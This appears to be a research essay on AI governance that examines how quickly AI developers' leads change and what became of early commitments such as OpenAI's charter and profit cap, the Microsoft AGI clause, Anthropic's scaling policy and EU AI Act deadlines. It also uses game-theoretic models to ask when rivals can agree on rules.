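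When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others.

OpenAI's record shows a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that, across 13 OpenAI models, the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation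 does not require AI to have sped up research. If so, OpenAI was catching up after a long delay, and the curve may soon flatten. It would also show that a company can fall behind in one part of the work for two years and recover within months.

Acceleration can widen a lead or shrink it, depending on who gets the benefit. Suppose a leader gains *v* points a month on some index of capability. A follower gains *w* points from its own research and also closes a fraction *k* of the gap each month by copying, for example by hiring the leader's staff or studying its products. The gap grows by *v* − *w* − *k* × gap each month, so it settles at

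Gap = (*v* − *w*)/*k*.

The table uses invented figures, starting with a gap of 8 points. The last column shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

| What changes | *v* | *w* | *k* | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 8 | 4 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 24 | 6 |
| Both companies' research doubles in speed | 4 | 2 | 1/8 | 16 | 4 |
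| Research and copying both double in speed | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |

A leader that keeps its best research assistant to itself triples the capability gap. If everyone can buy the same assistant, and it is as good at copying as at inventing, the capability gap stays the same and the follower is only two months behind. In the third row, the follower is still four months behind, although the capability gap has doubled. The capability gap probably matters more for a decisive strategic advantage than the number of months.

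Some evidence supports each possibility. Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, which favours the leaders. But copying works well at present, because otherwise open-weight models would be further behind and nobody would bother to crack down on distillation. Copying would become harder if a company stopped releasing its best models, and the companies closest to automating their research have the most reason to stop.

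### Four views of the window

Those who think there is still time to reach an agreement can point to how often the lead changes. Stanford's report and Gul's account of Chinese competition provide some of the best evidence for this view, though neither is about when to negotiate. The evidence is persuasive for the three leading companies but less so for the United States and China, since China never led on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025. It also comes from a period when people did most of the research.

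MacAskill and Moorhouse think the window is closing. They add that treaties can take years to negotiate, which is a practical reason to hurry, and that AI may not speed this up much. Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away, and he writes that "we are running out of time", though he worries more about people losing control of AI than about one company winning. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes that Anthropic has already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's estimates support this view, but faster progress at one company doesn't show that its rivals are dropping out of contention.

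For most of the world, the chance to settle AI rules before the leaders are known may have ended when a few companies and countries acquired most of the computing power. Leicht describes the middle powers in similar terms, although he does not say when they lost their chance. If he is right, urging these countries to sign something quickly is poor advice, because signing quickly will not give them the leverage they lack.

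The most pessimistic view is that there was never a time when the two sides could have agreed, because each expects to win and so sees no reason to share. Leicht also thinks agreement before advanced AI arrives is nearly impossible, but for other reasons. The United States needs little from other countries on AI, and inspections would expose secrets that both powers guard closely. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they will change their minds faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, this last obstacle is a conflict of constitutional theories, and being uncertain about one's own position does nothing to resolve it.

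Moorhouse's example suggests that overconfidence alone would have to be extreme to rule out a deal between cautious governments. The recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is also weak evidence against this view. Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures. People who were sure of winning would have less reason to support such steps. But a company that believed it was ahead might also welcome a limit that preserved its lead.

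### How to tell which view is right

The view that everyone expects to win is the easiest to test in principle. A researcher could ask officials in Washington and Beijing, separately and in confidence, how likely their own country is to have the strongest AI in 2030. If both sides said 80%, at least one would be overconfident. Forecasts by outsiders would help show which, though informed people have recently been wrong about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration.

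To judge whether leads last, it helps to ask how well today's ranking predicts next year's. Suppose three companies are competing and the leader keeps first place from one month to the next with probability *s*. If it loses, each of the others is equally likely to take over. The chance that today's leader will be first in *n* months, including cases where it loses the lead and regains it, is

1/3 + (2/3) × ((3*s* − 1)/2)^*n*.

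With *s* = 0.9, today's leader has only a 43% chance of being first in a year, not much better than the one-in-three chance it would have if the current ranking had no predictive value. With *s* = 0.99, the chance is 89%. These two races would look similar for several months, so a few changes of leader in the autumn of 2026 are too little evidence to tell how much uncertainty is left. The formula also assumes that *s* stays constant, but those who think the window is closing expect *s* to rise.

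Public rankings may miss that rise if companies hold back their best models. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare their strongest internal models on the same date, using the same tests. It would need to compare the finished models as well as their pretraining loss to catch differences like the one between GPT-4o and o3. Publishing the full results would tell every company where it stood, which would reduce the uncertainty that makes agreement easier. The evaluator could instead report only whether the gap between the leader and the rest had grown since the last test.

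MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude models will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If that happens and the gap between companies' internal models stays small, acceleration alone will not have ended their chance to agree on rules before they know who will lead. But if one company's internal lead grows from one test to the next, its rivals will have much less time to reach an agreement than they would expect from the public rankings.

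## What became of early commitments by AI companies and governments

AI companies began making promises about very advanced AI years before any of them could build it. Most of these promises differ from the agreements Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, because each company made its own and got nothing from its rivals in return. They still give some evidence of what happens to an early commitment as the time to keep it approaches, and how much that depends on whether an outsider can object.

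### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell, published a charter because it worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left too little time for safety. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

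In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival shared its values and was likely to build AGI first. Such a promise is hardest to keep when the race is close, because a laboratory a few weeks behind gives up a much better chance of finishing first than one that is years behind. OpenAI called the timing of AGI uncertain and could not tell how close the race would be when it had to keep the promise. It would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. No rival had signed anything, so none could demand help.

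### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI soon decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). It had about 100 employees when it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything left after investors and employees reached their caps would belong to the nonprofit. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap gave away profits that might never be earned. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps, and it warned that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

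According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in single digits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the cap and the charter's promise as safeguards on its incentives, and said the cap kept it from chasing unlimited profit at the risk of catastrophe. But *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a 2023 article in The Economist about a rule change that would raise the cap.

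By May 2025, OpenAI was reportedly worth $300 billion and had 400 million weekly users (Fortune, 2025). *Four predictions* points out that if the first investors had bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less, their stakes would already have grown a hundredfold. This ignores dilution from shares OpenAI issued later, but reaching the cap was no longer a remote possibility.

That month OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

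Altman's argument is only a partial explanation. If competition keeps profits low, a cap on enormous profits costs investors almost nothing, which explains why the cap mattered less but not why OpenAI had to remove it. The same letter contains a better reason. Altman expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and investors can put their money elsewhere. Although OpenAI had not learned that it would win the race, it had learned that it might earn enough for the cap to matter and that it had to compete for capital.

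### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license such technology but did not have to. A clause in the agreement let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was supposed to keep a world-changing technology from belonging to one profit-driven company.

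Some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable. Jin (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind on AI. Microsoft therefore knew quite well that its position was weak when it signed, but it knew much less about when AGI would arrive. Suppose the rights it could lose were worth $100 billion. The clause would have an expected cost of $1 billion if the chance of AGI during the contract were 1%, and $30 billion if the chance were 30%. A company with the same interests in both cases could accept the clause in the first and fight it in the second.

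Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed.

| Date | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Rights to the AGI technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion for the earliest investors | Rights to the AGI technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue and access to research methods, but not the models |
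| April 2026 | No test appears to remain | Nothing |

By mid-2025 Altman had suggested that AGI was within sight, and Nadella had dismissed such talk as hype. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, this was a disagreement about theories, but each man held the theory that suited his company. Microsoft also had more bargaining power than in 2019. According to Jin, it could veto major funding decisions that diluted its stake.

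In October 2025 Microsoft backed OpenAI's restructuring, and the two companies signed a new contract. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early.

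In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read this as the end of the AGI clause. The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and predictability. Microsoft had also hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025.

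Both companies agreed to each change, so each presumably expected to gain, and the changes would pass Buchanan's unanimity test if the companies were the only parties affected. But the clause was meant to protect the public, who had no say in the changes, and a unanimous agreement can still harm people who are not party to it.

### The restructuring and the two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. This time some outsiders could object, because OpenAI had registered as a charity in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could review the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents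 a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI dropped the original plan in May 2025 and carried out a different one that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires three weeks' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court will hear any disputes.

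These conditions made part of OpenAI's original promise enforceable. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, describes a weakness in them. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards at the outset, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

The attorneys general did not preserve the profit cap. The foundation exchanged its right to all profits above the cap for a stake of about 26%. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, valued that stake at $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

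Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the cap had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually pays out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap and will receive $312 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the figures are $9 trillion and $2.6 trillion. The stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the cap only if the total payout is below about $1.35 trillion. These figures are invented and leave out the extra shares and the nonprofit's small earlier stake. OpenAI has not published the real caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual difference. But the nonprofit loses most from the exchange if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

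Both attorneys general required the new company to use the charter's principles, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this a key concession. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that the charter's promise to help a rival is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April, contains neither the promise nor any mention of the charter. Altman wrote that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change the principles and noted that OpenAI was now "a much larger force in the world". Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival, which goes a little too far because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

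OpenAI's position had changed since 2018. Weeks before Altman published the new principles, the company was telling investors that it had more computing power than Anthropic, which was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). By then, the promise to help a safety-minded rival might have applied to a particular company. This fits the idea that people abandon rules once they know whom the rules will help, but Altman did not give it as a reason, and OpenAI has never had to decide whether the promise's trigger has been met.

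### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. The policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic described the first levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

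Readers can follow individual commitments through Anthropic's (2026) change log, last updated in May, and the company's explanation of the February 2026 rewrite.

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Missed once by three days, then changed to six months in October 2024 |
| Add stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, from May 2025 |
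| Protect models from theft at the same level | Narrowed in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders |
| Report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 |

Anthropic called the change about insiders minor, and the earlier text had already excluded some insiders. But the company made the change in the same month it first applied the safeguards, when it had the most reason to want an easier standard.

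Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, it had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but its models were passing most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, and this did not prove that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it finished. Second, the American government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

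Executives put more weight on competition. One told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A company with a three-month lead, for example, would be about three months behind after pausing alone for six months, but would keep its lead if all its rivals paused too.

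This argument is just as strong for a company that doesn't know whether it is ahead. Uncertainty about who will win gives rivals a reason to agree to a common rule, but it doesn't make a company more likely to keep a promise that its rivals haven't made. Anthropic's competitive position may still have influenced its decision. It had more to lose from a pause in 2026, when it was catching up with OpenAI, than in 2023, but nothing it has published shows how much this mattered.

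People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. An escape clause in the policy allowed the change, but people who relied on the promise without noticing the clause still lost something.

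Nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the change. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This adds a check on Anthropic's reporting but does not restore the duty to pause.

The less demanding parts of the policy lasted better and spread. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards while turning some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company can publish a plan without falling behind its competitors, so rivals had less reason to resist.

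On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers either an observed or an expected doubling of the overall rate of progress due to AI. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had concluded that the company had understated the acceleration in its August report.

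Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model that dramatically sped up progress would have required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide them in time. The company made pausing optional in February, less than nine months before it announced that it had reached the threshold.

### Europe's postponed duties

Governments can bind unwilling companies, but they can also change their own laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according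 to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. These two reasons are enough to explain the delay. New knowledge of who was leading in AI explains little of it. The duties fall on companies that supply or use AI for sensitive purposes, wherever the strongest models come from, and Europeans already knew in 2024 that most of those models were American.

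The Commission could not postpone the high-risk duties alone, because the European Parliament and the member states also had to approve the change. That took eight months of public argument, whereas Anthropic could drop its pause commitment whenever its leadership agreed. Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban apps that create fake nude images of people, and the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. The high-risk duties remain law, but nobody has had to comply with them yet, and lawmakers could postpone them again.

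### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. This was much later in the race, when everyone knew which firms were leading. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither deadline had arrived by December 5, so it was too early to judge compliance. The order is awkward because companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are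 due.

The Accord is evidence that rivals can agree on something after the leaders are known, but the steps in it would hardly change who is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic already had people working on safety, and an auditor's fee is tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The companies have much less reason to break such a promise than a promise to stop training or give away profits, so even full compliance would be little evidence that they would keep the harder promises.

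The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law, though it may annoy a government that can cause it trouble in other ways. The value of the audits will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and what they are allowed to publish. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, was redacted.

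## What is lost by deciding early, and how rules can allow for revision

People who cannot tell whom a rule will favour often cannot tell what else it will do. The delegates at Philadelphia had little basis for predicting who would gain from their electoral college, and they also did not foresee how it would work. Each elector voted for two people without saying which of them should be president, and in 1800 Thomas Jefferson tied with his running mate, Aaron Burr. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. The states changed the rule in 1804. A mistake like this is harder to correct when somebody benefits from it and can veto the change.

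### The case for waiting

David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and it also applies to rules. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, people who choose rules early are more likely to share constitutional interests, but their constitutional theories may be little better than guesses.

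Moorhouse favours some early deals, but his main worry in a piece for Forethought is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. He distinguishes this from ordinary regret. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost the price of the insurance, but was still sensible to buy it. By contrast, people who sell a claim to future resources because they cannot imagine a use for them may later realise that the sale was foolish from the start. If AI did most jobs by then, they might be unable to earn the wealth back.

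His example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich. Equal starting positions had not protected people from buyers who understood the vouchers better. A country with few AI experts could make the same mistake in a deal with one that has many, although governments have advisers and are rarely so short of cash.

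Waiting can also do permanent damage. In *Learning and international environmental agreements* (2008), Kolstad and Ulph describe this choice for climate policy. A government that waits for better evidence can speed up later if the news is bad, but greenhouse gases will have accumulated in the meantime. A government that acts early may spend money on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. *Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reported a clear consensus in new research that the prospect of learning more did not justify postponing emissions cuts. Waiting to set AI rules can similarly allow a leader to build a lead that rivals can no longer close.

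### Agreeing before or after countries learn who gains

New information can't make a sensible person who decides alone worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. With several decision-makers, information also changes what the others will agree to. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem affects them, and so more likely to form a coalition. Better science could therefore leave them worse off.

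Their model has three countries, each deciding how much pollution to cut. Cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. At first nobody knows which country has which value, so each expects a value of 2. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) uses these values for three countries in its version of the model.

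A country acting alone cuts pollution until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. Each of the three countries therefore cuts 2 units, for a total of 6, and expects a net benefit of 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. Countries that sign an agreement count the benefit to all the signatories. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18.

If one country stays out, the other two cut 4 units each and the outsider cuts 2. The outsider then expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as it would get by signing. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country will sign, so all three sign.

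Now suppose the countries learn their values before deciding whether to sign.

| Value of each unit cut | Net benefit if all three sign | Net benefit if only this country stays out | Net benefit if nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country with the lowest value refuses to sign. The other two cannot make an agreement without it, because the middle country would get 9.5 from a two-country agreement and 10 from acting alone. Every other pair fails for a similar reason. The total benefit is 29, compared with 54 if all three had signed before learning their values.

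Na and Shin's conclusion depends on countries being unable to pay one another. If the country with the highest value pays 11.5 to the lowest and 1 to the middle one, the three end up with 11.5, 19 and 23.5, from lowest value to highest. Each then does better by signing than by staying out, so the agreement no longer depends on a tie. The model also assumes that countries cannot withdraw after learning their values. Without that assumption, the commitment problem returns, because a country that signed early and then found it had the lowest value would get nothing by staying in and 10.5 by leaving.

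Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, allowed side payments among any number of countries and found that the timing of negotiations made little difference. How the other countries would respond if one left mattered more. In the paper's example of negotiation before learning, a country that left would get 10 instead of 18 if its departure ended the whole agreement.

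### When learning helps

Learning is more useful when countries are unsure how much they will all gain. Suppose each unit cut is worth the same to all three countries, either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If they set their cuts before finding out the value, they cut 6 units each and expect a total gain of 54. If they find out first, they cut 3 units each when the value is 1 and 9 when it is 3, and the expected total rises to 67.5. All three sign whether they find out before or after, but finding out first lets them choose better amounts.

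Kolstad and Ulph find that even learning about a danger common to all countries generally reduces welfare if each country must either pollute or stop completely. Suppose that twenty countries each gain 1 from polluting, and that each polluter harms every country by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. A group gains by stopping only if it has at least ten members when the harm is 0.1, or two when it is 0.5. No larger agreement is stable, because a member could leave and the rest would still not pollute.

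If the countries learn the cost before signing, the agreement produces a total gain of 10 in the mild case and 18 in the severe one, or 14 on average. If they do not know the cost, they act on its average of 0.3, so four countries sign and the expected gain is 20. Learning the cost first lowers the expected gain because the fewest countries sign when the damage is greatest.

Finus and Pintassilgo also studied countries that sign first, then learn, and then decide how much to cut. The table shows how this compares, in total benefit to all countries, with learning before deciding whether to sign.

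| What countries are unsure about | Can they pay one another? | Better order |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from cuts | No | Sign first |
| Who benefits from cuts | Yes | No difference with up to eight countries; learn first with nine or more |
| How much all of them benefit | Not needed | No difference |
| Whose cuts cost most | No | Sign first |
| Whose cuts cost most | Yes | No difference |

Signing first and setting the amounts later does at least as well in all but one case. In the model, though, signatories automatically choose the amounts that are best for them as a group. Real governments would argue about the amounts after learning who had to pay, so when they signed, they would need to agree on how to decide them.

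Uncertainty can also prevent a good agreement. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) contrasts its results with work by Fernandez and Rodrik, who found that people tend to keep the status quo when they can't tell who will gain from a reform. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers know they would each gain $10 from a reform. The other 60 know that 20 of them would gain $6 each and 40 would lose $4 each, but not who is in which group. Each of these 60 expects to lose about 67 cents, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 workers would gain from it. If all 100 were equally uncertain, each would expect to gain $3.60 and all would vote for it. Partial uncertainty can therefore be worse than either full uncertainty or full knowledge.

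For AI, these models suggest that the United States and China have reason to agree on how to share power before they know who will win the race, but to leave safety limits open until they know more about the danger. They can insure each other against losing the race, but not against a disaster that would hurt both equally.

### Limiting what a bad deal can cost

One of Moorhouse's safeguards is a cap on what anyone may commit early, for example 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. People would still make the deal before knowing who would gain, but if it proved foolish, they could lose no more than the capped share.

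Moorhouse proposed the cap for individuals, but it would also work in his example of two great powers, where the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If the winner had to hand over only 1,000 units, each side, given even odds of winning, would value the deal at about 3,000, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split. Transferring a tenth of the resources therefore achieves more than half of the possible gain, because the first units matter most to a side that would otherwise have almost nothing. The winner also has less reason to cheat than under an equal split, since it gives up 1,000 units instead of 5,000.

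Another safeguard is a clause that allows an ill-judged deal to be voided. Courts can already release people from some contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not because of poor judgement alone. Moorhouse suggests that the parties could let a future AI model void their deal if signing it was foolish given what they knew at the time. The most reckless people would be the least likely to include such a clause, so he thinks the law could require it for some deals.

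By the time anyone applied the clause, both sides would know who had won, and the winner would have a strong reason to argue that the deal had been a mistake. Even a 10% chance that the judge would cancel an equal split reduces its value to each side from 5,000 units to about 3,400. The two powers could limit this loss by agreeing in advance that the loser would keep 1,000 units even if the judge cancelled the split, which would make the deal worth about 4,750 units to each.

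### Duties that start when AI reaches a threshold

Rules can also require specific actions once AI reaches a certain ability, without anyone having to predict when that will be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". If the same duty applies to whoever crosses the threshold first, rivals can agree to it while each still thinks another might be first.

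However, somebody has to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about this can block action, as disputes over thresholds have in climate talks. AI developers' published thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. A developer close to the threshold knows that it will bear the burden, so it has a reason to dispute the measurement or, as has happened with company scaling policies, to rewrite the duty.

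A limit on computing power is easier to measure, but it can become outdated. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty under which countries would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If better methods made training ten times as efficient, a model just under the limit could do what once required 10²⁸. The draft therefore lets the new international organisation adjust the limit.

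The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the draft does not list changing the limit among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The United States could therefore apparently change the limit alone, after learning how the change would affect it. A formula that lowered the limit as training became more efficient would leave less room for this, although the formula could also turn out to be wrong.

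The draft also postpones the permanent arrangements for up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner. Countries would then be bargaining after the technology existed. The proposal partly makes up for this by giving the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The weaker members would know by then that they were weaker, but the switches would still give them some bargaining power.

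*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. If everyone complied, nobody could pull much further ahead during the halt, so much of the uncertainty about who would win would remain. But any country that expected to lead afterwards would have a reason to declare early that development is safe.

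### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill's proposal, which Forethought published in January 2026, would start negotiations when a threshold is reached. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance that it would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, resources in space and the rights of AI systems that might be conscious.

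MacAskill wants the convention to be late enough that political leaders take the danger seriously and AI can help the delegates think, but early enough that no country is far more powerful than the others. There may be no date that meets both conditions. His plan works best if the United States is well over a month ahead, so that it can pause without losing its lead, and he expects the United States to have the final say. The delegates would therefore know which country was the favourite, but perhaps not whether its lead would be decisive, and that uncertainty may be enough for a deal.

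A month is a short time to write several treaties, given that the Philadelphia convention took almost four months to write one constitution. MacAskill replies that knowing a convention was coming would encourage people to prepare drafts, and that the delegates could extend the pause. He thinks the best alternative is to write detailed rules now, but that this would mean doing without the better information and AI help available later. Countries could also agree now on how the convention would vote and what would happen if it failed, and leave the detailed rules to the convention.

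A commenter on the proposal suggested that some countries might make larger concessions because they don't expect an intelligence explosion. Such countries would be easier to persuade, but also more likely to want to back out if one happened.

### A ten-year deal

Expiry and review dates make it safer to sign an agreement whose effects are uncertain. Moorhouse thinks the Antarctic Treaty may have been possible because it provided for a review after 30 years. But a fixed date also encourages the parties to race to be stronger when it arrives.

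Suppose the United States and China agree to share AI resources equally for ten years and then renegotiate. Both think there is an 80% chance that by year nine the United States will be far stronger and have a 95% chance of winning everything if the deal lapses. They see a 20% chance that China will be in that position instead. The United States' chance of winning without a deal, as estimated today, is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

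In year nine, the stronger side will refuse to renew the equal split, because it would get 5,000 of Moorhouse's 10,000 units and it values its chance of winning everything at 6,310. The weaker side will accept anything above 1.6 units. If they divide the surplus from a new deal equally, the stronger side will get 8,154 units and the weaker side 1,846.

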